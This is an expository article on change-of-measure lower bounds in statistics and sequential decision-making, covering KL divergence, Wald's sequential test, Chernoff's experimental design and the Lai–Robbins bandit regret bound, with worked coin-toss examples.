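# Change-of-measure lower bounds for bandits, reinforcement learning and other sequential decisions

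## What a lower bound claims, and the tools for proving one

A change-of-measure lower bound proves that no algorithm can solve a given learning problem with fewer than a certain number of observations, or with less than a certain loss. In sequential decision problems, the learner acts, observes the result and acts again. The central step of the proof, called a change of measure, uses the probability of an event under one possible state of the world to bound the probability of the same event under a second state that produces nearly the same data. An algorithm that cannot distinguish the two states behaves similarly in both, so if no behaviour suits both, it does badly in at least one.

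### The decision problems

The simplest setting is the bandit problem. A learner has K options, called arms, whose reward distributions it does not know. In each of T rounds it picks one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, but it never sees the rewards the other arms would have given. A doctor choosing between two drugs for a stream of patients faces this problem, and medical trials led William Thompson to it in 1933. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush commissioned a two-armed slot machine to study how people learn.

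An instance ν is a complete list of the K reward distributions. Write μ_a for the mean reward of arm a, μ* for the largest mean, and N_a(T) for the number of times the learner pulls arm a in T rounds. The regret is the expected reward lost by not playing the best arm throughout:

R_T(ν) = T μ* − E_ν[total reward] = Σ_a (μ* − μ_a) E_ν[N_a(T)].

If one drug cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, an algorithm that gives the worse drug to an average of 200 patients out of 1,000 has a regret of 20 cures.

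Regret adds up the losses from all of the learner's poor choices. Sometimes only the final answer matters, as when a company tests two versions of a web page to learn which one sells more. The natural measure is then sample complexity, the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) compares two versions of this task. With fixed confidence, the algorithm decides when to stop but may name a wrong arm with probability at most δ. If δ = 0.05, the company keeps the test running until it can be 95% sure. With a fixed budget, the company allots, say, 10,000 visitors in advance and wants the smallest error probability it can achieve with that number.

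A Markov decision process adds states to a bandit. Each action yields a reward and moves the learner at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For example, when a robot crosses a room, each motor command changes where it stands and so what it can do next. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state.

### Two kinds of claim

One algorithm that solves a problem is enough to prove that the problem is easy. As Foster and Rakhlin (2023) stress in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a lower bound must hold for every algorithm, including those nobody has written down yet.

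A minimax lower bound says that every algorithm does badly on at least one instance in a class. For regret it bounds from below the quantity

inf over algorithms of sup over instances ν of R_T(ν).

Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a minimax lower bound as a game in which one player proposes an algorithm and an opponent, having read it, picks the instance. The instance can depend on the algorithm, so the bound holds even if two algorithms fail on different instances. However, a minimax bound gives no information about easy instances. If one drug cures 90% of patients and the other 10%, a good algorithm identifies the better drug after a handful of patients, and a bound derived from nearly equal drugs does not limit how well an algorithm can do in that case.

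Instance-dependent lower bounds fill this gap by giving a separate number for each ν, but they need a condition on the algorithm. An algorithm that always plays arm 1 has zero regret on every instance where arm 1 is best. The same is true of the other arms, so for any instance some algorithm has zero regret, and no positive lower bound can hold there for all algorithms. However, on instances where arm 1 is not best, always playing it adds a fixed amount of regret per round. The usual remedy is therefore to consider only algorithms that do reasonably well on the whole class, for instance those whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every instance. In the fixed-confidence setting, the problem already includes such a condition, because the error probability must stay below δ on every instance. An algorithm that always answers "arm 1" without sampling violates this condition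 wherever arm 1 is not best.

### The likelihood ratio

Let P be the distribution of the data under instance ν, and P′ the distribution under an alternative ν′. For a particular record of data h, write p(h) and p′(h) for its probabilities (or densities) under the two. The log-likelihood ratio is

L(h) = log( p(h) / p′(h) ).

It is positive when the data favour ν and negative when they favour ν′. For any event E,

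P′(E) = Σ_{h in E} p′(h) = Σ_{h in E} p(h) · p′(h)/p(h) = E_P[ 1_E · exp(−L) ],

where 1_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. This is the basic change of measure: a probability under ν′ has become an average under ν. It requires only that no record possible under P′ be impossible under P. Kaufmann and colleagues prove it for bandit histories, including those that end at a random time of the algorithm's choosing.

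For example, suppose a coin is tossed ten times, and it is fair under P but lands heads with probability 0.6 under P′. Any particular sequence with seven heads and three tails is 1.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 1.83 times as probable under P′ as under P. The probability of exactly seven heads, in any order, is 0.117 under P, so by the identity it is 0.117 × 1.83 ≈ 0.215 under P′.

In a proof the ratio varies from record to record and has to be brought under control somehow. Scarlett (2024), in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, separates additive from multiplicative ways of doing it. The additive way bounds the difference between P(A) and P′(A) by a single number valid for all events A. The multiplicative way picks a threshold γ and splits A according to whether p/p′ exceeds it, which gives

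P(A) ≤ P( p/p′ > γ ) + γ P′(A).

The choice between the additive and multiplicative bounds matters when A is rare. Suppose A has probability one in a million under P′. If the additive bound is 0.1, A could still have probability 0.1 under P. If the ratio almost never exceeds 100 under P, the multiplicative bound limits P(A) to at most about one in ten thousand.

### Three distances between distributions

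Total variation distance is the additive number just described, in its smallest valid form:

TV(P, P′) = sup over events A of |P(A) − P′(A)|.

The total variation distance TV(P, P′) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how well a test can distinguish ν from ν′. Suppose a test declares ν′ when the event A occurs, and ν otherwise. Its two error probabilities are P(A) and P′(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is the event that A does not occur. Their sum is 1 − (P′(A) − P(A)), which is at least 1 − TV(P, P′). Declaring ν′ exactly when p′ is larger than p attains this bound, so 1 − TV(P, P′) is the smallest sum any test can achieve.

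KL divergence is the expected log-likelihood ratio under the first distribution:

KL(P, P′) = E_P[L] = E_P[ log(p/p′) ].

The KL divergence between two coins with biases p and q is kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)). For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance Δ apart, it is Δ²/(2σ²). *Information-theoretic lower bounds* (Koehler, 2026) explains it as the extra message length per symbol from using a code designed for P′ on data that come from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if an event has positive probability under P but zero probability under P′. It is convenient to work with because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence for n independent observations is n times that for one.

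Squared Hellinger distance is

H²(P, P′) = ∫ (√p − √p′)² = 2 − 2 ∫ √(p p′).

The squared Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 2, so it is always finite. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.01 and another never does. The KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite because only the first can land heads, but the squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.01 because heads are rare. The squared Hellinger distance does not add exactly over independent observations, but the integral ∫√(p p′) multiplies, which is nearly as useful.

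The three satisfy TV² ≤ H² ≤ KL. For one toss of a coin with bias 0.5 against one with bias 0.6, the values are 0.0100, 0.0101 and 0.0204.

### Three inequalities

The data processing inequality says that summarising data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The summary that matters most here is the coarsest, a record of whether some event E happened. For that case the inequality reads

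kl( P(E), P′(E) ) ≤ KL(P, P′).

Kaufmann and colleagues derive it from the change-of-measure identity. Conditional on E, the average of exp(−L) is at least exp of the average of −L, by Jensen's inequality. The identity then gives P′(E) ≥ P(E) · exp(−E_P[L | E]), which rearranges to E_P[L | E] ≥ log(P(E)/P′(E)). The same argument applies to the complement of E. Weighting the two inequalities by P(E) and 1 − P(E) and adding them gives the result.

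Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into total variation:

TV(P, P′) ≤ √( KL(P, P′)/2 ).

Pinsker's inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2), follows from the data processing inequality and the bound kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)² for coins with biases p and q. It is close to the best possible when the divergence is small. When the divergence exceeds 2, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality is useless because total variation is never more than 1.

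The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality covers the other end. For every event A,

P(A) + P′(Aᶜ) ≥ ½ exp( −KL(P, P′) ).

However large the divergence, the sum of the two errors stays above a positive number. The proof that Lattimore and Szepesvári give has two steps. The sum of errors is at least ∫ min(p, p′), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(∫√(p p′))² ≤ ∫ min(p, p′) · ∫ max(p, p′) ≤ 2 ∫ min(p, p′).

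Then Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, gives (∫√(p p′))² ≥ exp(−KL). Since ∫√(p p′) is the Hellinger integral, the argument first gives a bound in terms of Hellinger distance, which Jensen's inequality then weakens to one in terms of KL divergence.

In *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, Canonne (2022) recommends a sharper form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which is at most √2 times Pinsker's bound. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to a divergence of about 1.594, and the sharper Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter beyond that. The proofs in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) reduce both inequalities to a comparison of two coins. Pinsker's inequality suits arguments in which the algorithm fails with constant probability, such as one quarter, while Bretagnolle–Huber suits those in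 which the error probability δ is small and the lower bound should grow as δ shrinks.

### Le Cam's two-point method, with two coins

The oldest way of using these tools, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, compares two instances. An answer that is good for one must be bad for the other, and the data must look nearly the same under both. Lattimore and Szepesvári call these requirements competition and similarity. Moving the instances further apart increases the loss from a mistake but makes a mistake less likely, so the best lower bound comes from balancing the two requirements.

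A problem with no actions to choose illustrates the method. A coin has bias 0.5 or 0.6, and after n independent tosses a rule must decide which, with error probability at most 5% in either case. How large must n be?

Let P be the distribution of n tosses of the fair coin, P′ that of n tosses of the other, and A the event that the rule declares the coin biased. The requirement is P(A) ≤ 0.05 and P′(Aᶜ) ≤ 0.05, so the errors sum to at most 0.1. One toss has divergence

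kl(0.5, 0.6) = ½ log(1/0.96) ≈ 0.0204,

and n tosses have 0.0204 n. Bretagnolle–Huber then gives

0.1 ≥ P(A) + P′(Aᶜ) ≥ ½ exp(−0.0204 n),

so exp(−0.0204 n) ≤ 0.2, and n ≥ log 5 / 0.0204 ≈ 78.9. No rule can meet the requirement with fewer than 79 tosses. The argument never asked how the rule works.

Using KL divergence gives a stronger bound here than working with total variation directly. Total variation determines how well a test can distinguish two distributions, but for n independent tosses we know only that it is at most n times the total variation of one toss. That is 0.1n here, which gives only n ≥ 9. Other arguments about the same tosses improve on the lower bound of 79, as the table shows for two levels of error.

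| Argument | Tosses for errors of at most 5% | Tosses for errors of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, added toss by toss | at least 9 | at least 10 |
| Pinsker | at least 80 | at least 98 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | at least 79 | at least 271 |
| Data processing, with kl(δ, 1−δ) | at least 130 | at least 338 |
| Hellinger integral, without the Jensen step | at least 159 | at least 544 |
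| Counting heads, with Hoeffding's inequality | 600 are enough | 1,382 are enough |

The last row comes from a specific rule that declares the coin biased when more than 55% of the tosses are heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, shows that each error probability of this rule is at most exp(−n/200). A normal approximation suggests that about 270 tosses are actually needed to bring each error down to 5%. The Bretagnolle–Huber figure is therefore too low by a factor of more than three, which is typical. These inequalities reliably capture how the answer scales but are less accurate about the constant factor.

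The scaling is easy to read off. Replace 0.6 by ½ + ε and 5% by δ. The same steps give

n ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / kl(½, ½+ε), where kl(½, ½+ε) = ½ log( 1/(1−4ε²) ).

This divergence is close to 2ε² for small ε and at most (8/3)ε² for ε up to ¼, so the number of tosses grows at least like log(1/δ)/ε². Halving the bias roughly quadruples the bound. At 5% error, it is 79 tosses for ε = 0.1, 321 for ε = 0.05 and 8,046 for ε = 0.01. Counting heads succeeds with 2 log(1/δ)/ε² tosses, so this growth rate is correct up to a constant factor.

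Pinsker's inequality gives the correct dependence on ε but not on δ. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, uses it to show that identifying either coin with probability 90% takes at least 8/(25ε²) tosses. But as Canonne points out, this method can never produce the factor log(1/δ), because even when the total variation is 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a divergence of only 2. The figures in its row of the table therefore barely rise as δ shrinks, and for these coins the bound cannot exceed 98 tosses even if δ is one in a billion.

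The method also covers estimation, where the answer is a number and the original problem has no hypotheses to test. Scarlett's example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ² from n samples. The two candidate means are +ε and −ε, with ε² = σ²/(4n). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data is at most ½. Any rule for guessing the sign of the mean therefore has error probabilities under the two candidates that sum to at least ½ and average at least ¼. An estimate with the wrong sign misses by at least ε, so the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least ε²/4 = σ²/(16n). The sample mean achieves σ²/n, so the bound again matches up to a constant factor.

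Comparing two instances is sometimes not enough. Problems with many possible answers need the methods of Fano and Assouad, which compare many instances at once.

### When the learner chooses the data

In the coin problem, the amount of information was known before the first toss. It was 0.0204 n for every rule, because no rule could affect the observations.

The same coins can be used in a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 gives reward 1 with probability 0.55 in both instances, while arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability 0.5 under ν and 0.6 under ν′. Arm 1 is best under ν and arm 2 under ν′, and only pulls of arm 2 help to tell the instances apart. Each pull of arm 2 adds 0.0204 to the divergence between the two histories, as before. The divergence after T rounds therefore depends on the algorithm and can be anything from 0 to 0.0204 T. It is 0.0204 T if the learner always plays arm 2, half that if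 it alternates between the arms, and 0 if it never plays arm 2, however large T is.

Under ν, each pull of arm 2 reduces expected reward by 0.05, so an algorithm that does well on ν collects little of the evidence it would need on ν′. The number of times it pulls arm 2 is also random, because each choice depends on earlier rewards. In the fixed-confidence setting, the total number of observations is random too.

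A lower bound must hold for all such algorithms, so its proof cannot start by computing the information, as the coin proof did, and often cannot start by fixing the two instances either. Foster and Rakhlin note that the classical two-point method chooses its two instances without regard to the algorithm, whereas a bandit proof first examines how the algorithm behaves on one instance and then builds the second by changing something the algorithm rarely samples. Without that adaptation, the number of arms would not appear in the bound.

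## Sequential tests and chosen experiments, 1945 to 1959

A learner that controls its own data can decide when to stop and what to observe next. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied only the decision to stop. His problem has one source of data and two candidate distributions. After each observation, the learner either takes another or decides between the two distributions.

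### Wald's test

Suppose the observations X₁, X₂, … are independent, with density p under ν and p′ under ν′. After n of them the log-likelihood ratio is

L_n = Σ_{i≤n} log( p(X_i)/p′(X_i) ).

Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps sampling while L_n lies between two thresholds. It declares ν if L_n reaches the upper threshold and ν′ if it reaches the lower one. For a target error probability of δ under each hypothesis, the thresholds are ± log((1−δ)/δ).

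With the coins of bias 0.5 and 0.6, each tail raises L by log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 and each head lowers it by 0.182. At δ = 0.05 the thresholds are ±2.944. The test therefore declares the coin fair if the first 14 tosses are all tails, and biased if the first 17 are all heads. With a mix of heads and tails, it can take hundreds of tosses.

The thresholds limit the errors through the basic change of measure. Every record on which the test declares ν is at least (1−δ)/δ times as probable under ν as under ν′. Summing over those records gives

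P′(declare ν) ≤ (δ/(1−δ)) · P(declare ν),

and the mirror-image inequality holds for declaring ν′. Adding the two shows that the error probabilities sum to at most 2δ.

### The lower bound

Now let τ be the stopping time of any test at all, with a finite mean, and let D = KL(p, p′) be the divergence of one observation. Wald's identity says that

E_ν[L_τ] = D · E_ν[τ].

This needs a proof because the test may stop just when L happens to be large. It would be obvious for a fixed number of observations. L_τ is the sum over all i of the i-th term multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 if the test reaches observation i. Whether it does depends only on the first i − 1 observations, so the indicator is independent of the i-th term, whose mean is D. The expected sum is therefore D · Σ_i P(τ ≥ i), which equals D · E_ν[τ].

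The left-hand side of the identity is the KL divergence between the two distributions of the record at the moment of stopping. Apply data processing to the event that the test declares ν, which has probability at least 1 − δ under ν and at most δ under ν′. The result is Wald's lower bound:

E_ν[τ] ≥ kl(1−δ, δ) / D, where kl(1−δ, δ) = (1−2δ) log((1−δ)/δ).

At δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.650. For the coins, this gives an average of at least 2.650/0.0204 ≈ 130 tosses if the coin is fair, and at least 2.650/0.0201 ≈ 132 if it is biased. The bound of 130 that held for a fixed number of tosses therefore also holds for the average number of tosses in a test that can stop at any time.

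Bretagnolle–Huber gave a lower bound of only 79 tosses, because it requires a total divergence of log(1/(4δ)) = 1.61, while data processing requires 2.65. Part of the difference arises because Bretagnolle–Huber uses only the fact that the two error probabilities sum to at most 0.1. A test could meet that condition by almost never erring on the fair coin and erring nearly 10% of the time on the biased one, and such a test needs a divergence of only 2.30, or 113 tosses. The remaining drop from 113 to 79 comes from loose inequalities in the Bretagnolle–Huber proof. The two requirements differ by at most log 4 while both grow like log(1/δ), so the choice between them matters less as δ shrinks.

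Wald's test would meet the lower bound with equality if L always landed exactly on a threshold when the test stopped. With coin tosses, L can overshoot the threshold by up to one step, and roughly allowing for this puts the average number of tosses for the fair coin near 136. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error probabilities as small has a lower average under either hypothesis, so the overshoot is unavoidable.

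That optimality holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true. If the bias is instead 0.55, L drifts in neither direction. With thresholds set for 0.1% error, Wald's test then takes about 1,170 tosses on average, whereas a fixed-size test needs only about 940 to separate 0.5 from 0.6 at that error level.

In practice, the lower bound for Wald's test is also loose because it uses the permitted error δ, while the test's real error probability is smaller. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) split the gap between standard algorithms' performance and their lower bounds into separate terms and computed them on published data sets. For Wald's test, the largest term usually came from this difference in error probabilities. With the real error rates put in, the bound came much closer to the number of samples the test used.

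### What early stopping saves

Take two arms with normal rewards of variance σ², and suppose the experimenter knows the two means, a distance Δ apart, but not which arm has which. Sampling the arms alternately gives an average divergence of D = Δ²/(2σ²) per draw. In a sequential test L climbs by about D per draw and has to reach roughly log(1/δ), which takes

(2σ²/Δ²) · log(1/δ) draws.

After a fixed number n of draws, L_n is normal with mean nD and variance 2nD. The test errs when L_n falls on the wrong side of zero, which has probability about exp(−nD/4). Bringing this down to δ takes

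(8σ²/Δ²) · log(1/δ) draws,

four times as many. Kaufmann and colleagues use this pair of figures as their starting point. The fixed-size test must be long enough for even an unlucky run to recover, while the sequential test prolongs only the unlucky runs.

The factor of four is a limit for very small δ. With σ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, a more exact calculation gives about 55 draws for the sequential test and 153 for the fixed-sample test, a factor of 2.8. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, worked out the ratio for Brownian motion, the continuous limit of such sums. A continuous path cannot overshoot, so Wald's bound holds there with equality. When the two error probabilities are equal, the sequential test saves between 36% and 75% of the observations. The saving is 51% at an error probability of 5% and 64% at 0.1%, but it reaches 74% only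 at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If the limits on the two kinds of error are very different, the saving can shrink almost to nothing under the hypothesis for which the test runs longer.

It also depends on knowing the means. Kaufmann and colleagues show that for two normal arms with unknown means, the fixed-confidence and fixed-budget settings need the same number of samples to leading order.

### Choosing the experiment as well

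In *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959), Herman Chernoff added the second choice by letting the experimenter pick an experiment from a list before each observation. He had in mind a scientist who uses the results of tentative first experiments to construct more informative ones. KL_e(ν, ν′) is the divergence between the outcomes of experiment e under ν and under ν′. An experiment that is good for ruling out one alternative may be useless against another.

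The lower bound follows from Wald's argument with one change. Let N_e be the number of times the experimenter runs e before stopping. The experimenter picks e before seeing its outcome, so the indicator argument works for each experiment separately, and

E_ν[L_τ] = Σ_e E_ν[N_e] · KL_e(ν, ν′).

Data processing makes this at least kl(1−δ, δ) for every ν′ that calls for a different answer. Now write w_e = E_ν[N_e]/E_ν[τ] for the share of observations that go to e. The inequality holds for all such alternatives at once, so it holds for the one that these shares separate least well from ν:

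E_ν[τ] · min_{ν′} Σ_e w_e KL_e(ν, ν′) ≥ kl(1−δ, δ).

The shares depend on the procedure, but no procedure can do better than the best possible shares. Therefore

E_ν[τ] ≥ kl(1−δ, δ) / I(ν), where I(ν) = max_w min_{ν′} Σ_e w_e KL_e(ν, ν′).

The reciprocal of I(ν) has the same form as the characteristic time in best-arm identification.

For a small example, suppose ν is true and there are two alternatives and two experiments, with these divergences per observation:

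| | Against alternative 1 | Against alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Experiment B | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A a quarter of the time, B otherwise | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Running only A takes a long time to rule out alternative 2. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.65/0.01 = 265 observations for A alone, about 133 for B alone, and 66 for the mixture. If we average the two columns with weight 1/3 on alternative 1 and 2/3 on alternative 2, both experiments score exactly 0.04, and so does every mixture of them. The smaller of a mixture's two entries cannot exceed this average, so no other mixture gives a smaller bound. This calculation solves a zero-sum game between an experimenter who picks experiments and an opponent who picks alternatives.

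The best shares depend on ν, which the experimenter does not know. Chernoff's procedure therefore treats the currently most likely instance as true and draws the next experiment using the best shares for that instance as probabilities. It stops when the log-likelihood ratio against every alternative with a different answer is large enough. If each observation adds c to the loss, the procedure's total expected loss is about c·log(1/c)/I(ν) as c goes to zero. According to Chernoff's 1973 survey, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, a procedure that does better on one instance must do worse by an order of magnitude on another. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the theory from finitely to infinitely many instances.

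Unequal costs change the bound only slightly, because I(ν) becomes the ratio of expected information to expected cost per observation. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) simulated a rule that maximised this ratio, and its total cost was at most about 415, compared with 855 for Chernoff's original rule.

The theory can greatly underestimate real sample sizes. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, tried Chernoff's procedure on the problem of finding the one odd coin among k, where the odd coin has bias 0.45 and the others 0.5. Once one coin looks odd, the best plan is to toss only that coin. Each toss then has divergence 0.0050 against every alternative, so with their stopping threshold of log 99 the theory predicts about 920 tosses, whatever k is. The simulated averages were 1,518 tosses for 3 coins and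 6,060 for 12, because it takes longer to find a coin that looks odd when there are more coins. Choosing the coins at random was much worse, at 2,695 and 24,206 tosses.

In a different three-coin problem, Chernoff's procedure needed 201 tosses on average and a rival rule based on entropy needed 140, although the theory predicted that the rival would be 20% less efficient. Chernoff conceded in 1973 that his procedure gives an estimate from a few observations "as much respect" as one from many. He also pointed out that the optimality result fails for questions such as whether one drug works better than another. Some instances of that problem lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two answers, where I(ν) goes to zero.

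### Tests that stop only to reject

Work on tests of power one shows what happens near such a boundary. A test of power one stops with probability 1 when the alternative is true and with probability at most δ when the null hypothesis is true. For example, a regulator monitoring a drug already on sale should eventually raise an alarm if the drug is harmful, but has no reason ever to stop monitoring if it is safe.

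Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove lower bounds for these tests when the null hypothesis is a whole set 𝒫 of distributions. Let Q be the true distribution, outside 𝒫. The event that the test stops has probability 1 under Q and at most δ under each P in 𝒫, and kl(1, δ) = log(1/δ). Wald's argument, applied to the P that is hardest to tell from Q, gives

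E_Q[τ] ≥ log(1/δ) / KL_inf(Q, 𝒫), where KL_inf(Q, 𝒫) = inf_{P in 𝒫} KL(Q, P).

If the null hypothesis is a fair coin and the true bias is 0.6, the bound at δ = 0.05 is (log 20)/0.0201 ≈ 149 tosses. The bound for the two-sided test, which may sometimes stop with the wrong answer, is lower, at 132 tosses. A one-sided version of Wald's test, which stops once the data are 1/δ times as probable under Q as under P, matches the 1/δ-dependent bound to leading order as δ goes to zero.

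Earlier versions of the bound covered particular families of distributions. Agrawal and colleagues assume nothing about 𝒫 or the set of alternatives, so their bound also applies, for example, to the set of all distributions on [0, 1] with a given mean. They also show that as δ falls through the values e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, τ/log(1/δ) eventually stays above any given number smaller than 1/KL_inf on almost every run. This is stronger than a bound on the average, which would allow a test to stop very early on most runs and very late on a few.

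Their second bound keeps δ fixed and moves the alternative towards the null hypothesis. R. H. Farrell found the effect in 1964 for one-parameter families. For normal data with variance 1, where the null hypothesis is a mean of at most zero and the true mean is Δ > 0, the expected sample size must grow like

(1/Δ²) · log log(1/Δ)

along some sequence of means shrinking to zero. Wald's bound has only the factor 1/Δ². The extra factor arises because the test does not know Δ and has to be ready for every size of effect.

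The proof uses the means Δ_i = e^{−i}. Under mean Δ_i, the test has expected stopping time E_i[τ], and with probability at least ½ it stops in a window from a constant multiple of 1/Δ_i² to a constant multiple of E_i[τ]. The data-processing inequality implies that under mean zero the test also stops in that window with probability at least ¼ exp(−Δ_i² E_i[τ]). If E_i[τ] were as small as c · e^{2i} · log i, this probability would be at least ¼ i^{−c}. If the chosen values of i are far enough apart, the windows do not overlap, so the sum of these probabilities cannot exceed δ. For small c the sum grows without limit, which is a contradiction.

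Agrawal and colleagues extend this to any sequence of alternatives that approaches a single member of 𝒫 closely enough, and they construct tests that match both bounds for several broad classes. Their counterexample shows that some condition of this kind is necessary. Each alternative Q_i has its own null distribution P_i, and different pairs have disjoint supports, so the first observation identifies the pair. The test then only has to distinguish two known distributions, which takes at most (log(1/δ) + log 2)/KL(Q_i, P_i) observations on average, with no iterated logarithm.

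## Why regret must grow logarithmically, 1985 to 1997

In Wald's and Chernoff's problems, the experimenter stops on reaching an answer, and the penalties for an error and for an observation are known in advance. A bandit learner designed for low regret has no stopping time and no error limit δ. It plays for T rounds and incurs regret only when it pulls a suboptimal arm. It still faces a testing problem, because it cannot safely neglect an arm until it has enough evidence that the arm is not the best, and how much evidence it needs depends on T.

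Suppose arm 1 gives reward 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability 0.5. After n pulls of arm 2, its average reward is probably near 0.5. If arm 2's true mean were slightly above 0.6, an average this low would still occur with probability roughly exp(−0.0204 n), where 0.0204 is the divergence kl(0.5, 0.6) from the coin problem. A learner that stopped pulling arm 2 after those n pulls would then lose a fixed amount in every remaining round. Its expected loss when arm 2 is better is of order T · exp(−0.0204 n), which is small only if n is at least about log T / 0.0204, so the learner in effect has to run Wald's test with δ = 1/T.

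### The Lai–Robbins theorem

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They assume that every arm's reward distribution belongs to a known family with one unknown parameter, such as the Bernoulli distributions or the normal distributions with a given variance. They also assume that the algorithm is consistent, which means that its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every instance. (Their own paper uses the word "consistent" for a weaker property, that the average reward approaches μ*.) Let ν* be the distribution of the best arm. Then every arm a with μ_a < μ* satisfies

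liminf_{T→∞} E_ν[N_a(T)] / log T ≥ 1 / KL(ν_a, ν*).

Multiplying by the gaps and adding over the arms gives the bound on regret:

liminf_{T→∞} R_T(ν) / log T ≥ Σ_{a: μ_a < μ*} (μ* − μ_a) / KL(ν_a, ν*).

For the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, a consistent algorithm must pull the worse arm about 49 log T times, since 1/0.0204 is about 49. At T = 10,000 that is 451 pulls, which gives a regret of about 45. Playing 100 times as many rounds adds only 226 more pulls.

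These figures are asymptotic, so the theorem does not guarantee 451 pulls at T = 10,000. A consistent algorithm could ignore arm 2 for the first 10,000 rounds, because consistency restricts only what happens as T grows. At T = 500 the formula gives 304 pulls, yet a learner that picks arms by tossing a fair coin pulls the worse arm only 250 times on average. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, simulated a standard algorithm on six Bernoulli arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05, and its regret stayed far below the asymptotic lower bound until T was extremely large.

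The formula is least informative when two arms are nearly equal, as Kaufmann and Garivier (2017) point out in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*. With means of 0.6 and 0.599, it gives about 480,000 log T pulls of the worse arm, or 4.4 million pulls in a game of 10,000 rounds. The regret in such a game cannot exceed 10.

In the limit, though, the theorem's lower bound is exact. Lai and Robbins constructed an algorithm that attains it for several families of distributions, including the normal, Bernoulli and Poisson. For each arm, the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound, roughly the largest mean that is still plausible given the arm's rewards. In each round it compares one arm, taken in rotation, with the current leader, and pulls that arm only if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's average. The confidence bound depends on both the number of rounds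 so far and the arm's record, so it rises slowly while the arm is idle, and eventually the algorithm pulls the arm again.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) compares two later versions of this idea for Bernoulli arms. One uses Hoeffding's inequality for the confidence bound, and its regret is about log T/(2Δ) for each worse arm with gap Δ. The other, KL-UCB, uses the divergence kl instead, and its constant multiplying log T comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins constant. For means 0.6 and 0.5, the two methods' constants are almost equal, at 5.0 and 4.9. For means 0.05 and 0.04, they are 50 and 8.9, because arms with means near 0 have little variance and Hoeffding's inequality does not account for variance.

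### The change of measure, step by step

The original proof starts from the instance ν with means 0.6 and 0.5. The alternative ν′ keeps arm 1 the same and raises the mean of arm 2 to some λ just above 0.6, which makes arm 2 the best. The proof is the same with more arms, since only one arm changes.

A history h lists the arms a₁, …, a_T and the rewards x₁, …, x_T. Write π_t(a_t | past) for the probability that the algorithm picks a_t after seeing the first t − 1 rounds. The probability of the whole history under ν is

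p(h) = Π_{t≤T} π_t(a_t | past) · p_{a_t}(x_t).

Under ν′ the formula is the same, except that arm 2's reward distribution is p′₂ instead of p₂. The algorithm sees the past but not the instance, so the factors π_t have the same values in both products and cancel in the ratio. The rewards from arm 1 cancel too. If Y_s is the s-th reward from arm 2, what remains is

L = Σ_{s ≤ N₂(T)} log( p₂(Y_s) / p′₂(Y_s) ).

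Even a complicated algorithm affects L only by deciding how many terms the sum has and when to add them. This cancellation lets a single proof cover every algorithm.

Let D = kl(0.5, λ), fix a small ε > 0 and set m = (1 − ε) log T / D. We want to show that P(N₂(T) < m) goes to zero. Let C be the event that N₂(T) < m and L ≤ (1 − ε/2) log T, meaning that the algorithm has pulled arm 2 only a few times and the likelihood ratio is not unusually large.

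Under ν′, event C is rare. Arm 2 is the best arm there, so by consistency E′[N₁(T)] grows more slowly than T^b for every b > 0. If N₂(T) < m, then N₁(T) > T − m, and Markov's inequality gives

P′(C) ≤ E′[N₁(T)] / (T − m),

which is eventually smaller than T^{b−1}, for any b > 0.

The change of measure carries this over to ν. Since L is at most (1 − ε/2) log T on C,

P′(C) = E[ 1_C · exp(−L) ] ≥ T^{−(1−ε/2)} · P(C).

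Therefore P(C) ≤ T^{1−ε/2} · P′(C). Consistency makes P′(C) small enough that the right-hand side is eventually smaller than T^{b−ε/2}, so choosing b below ε/2 makes P(C) go to zero.

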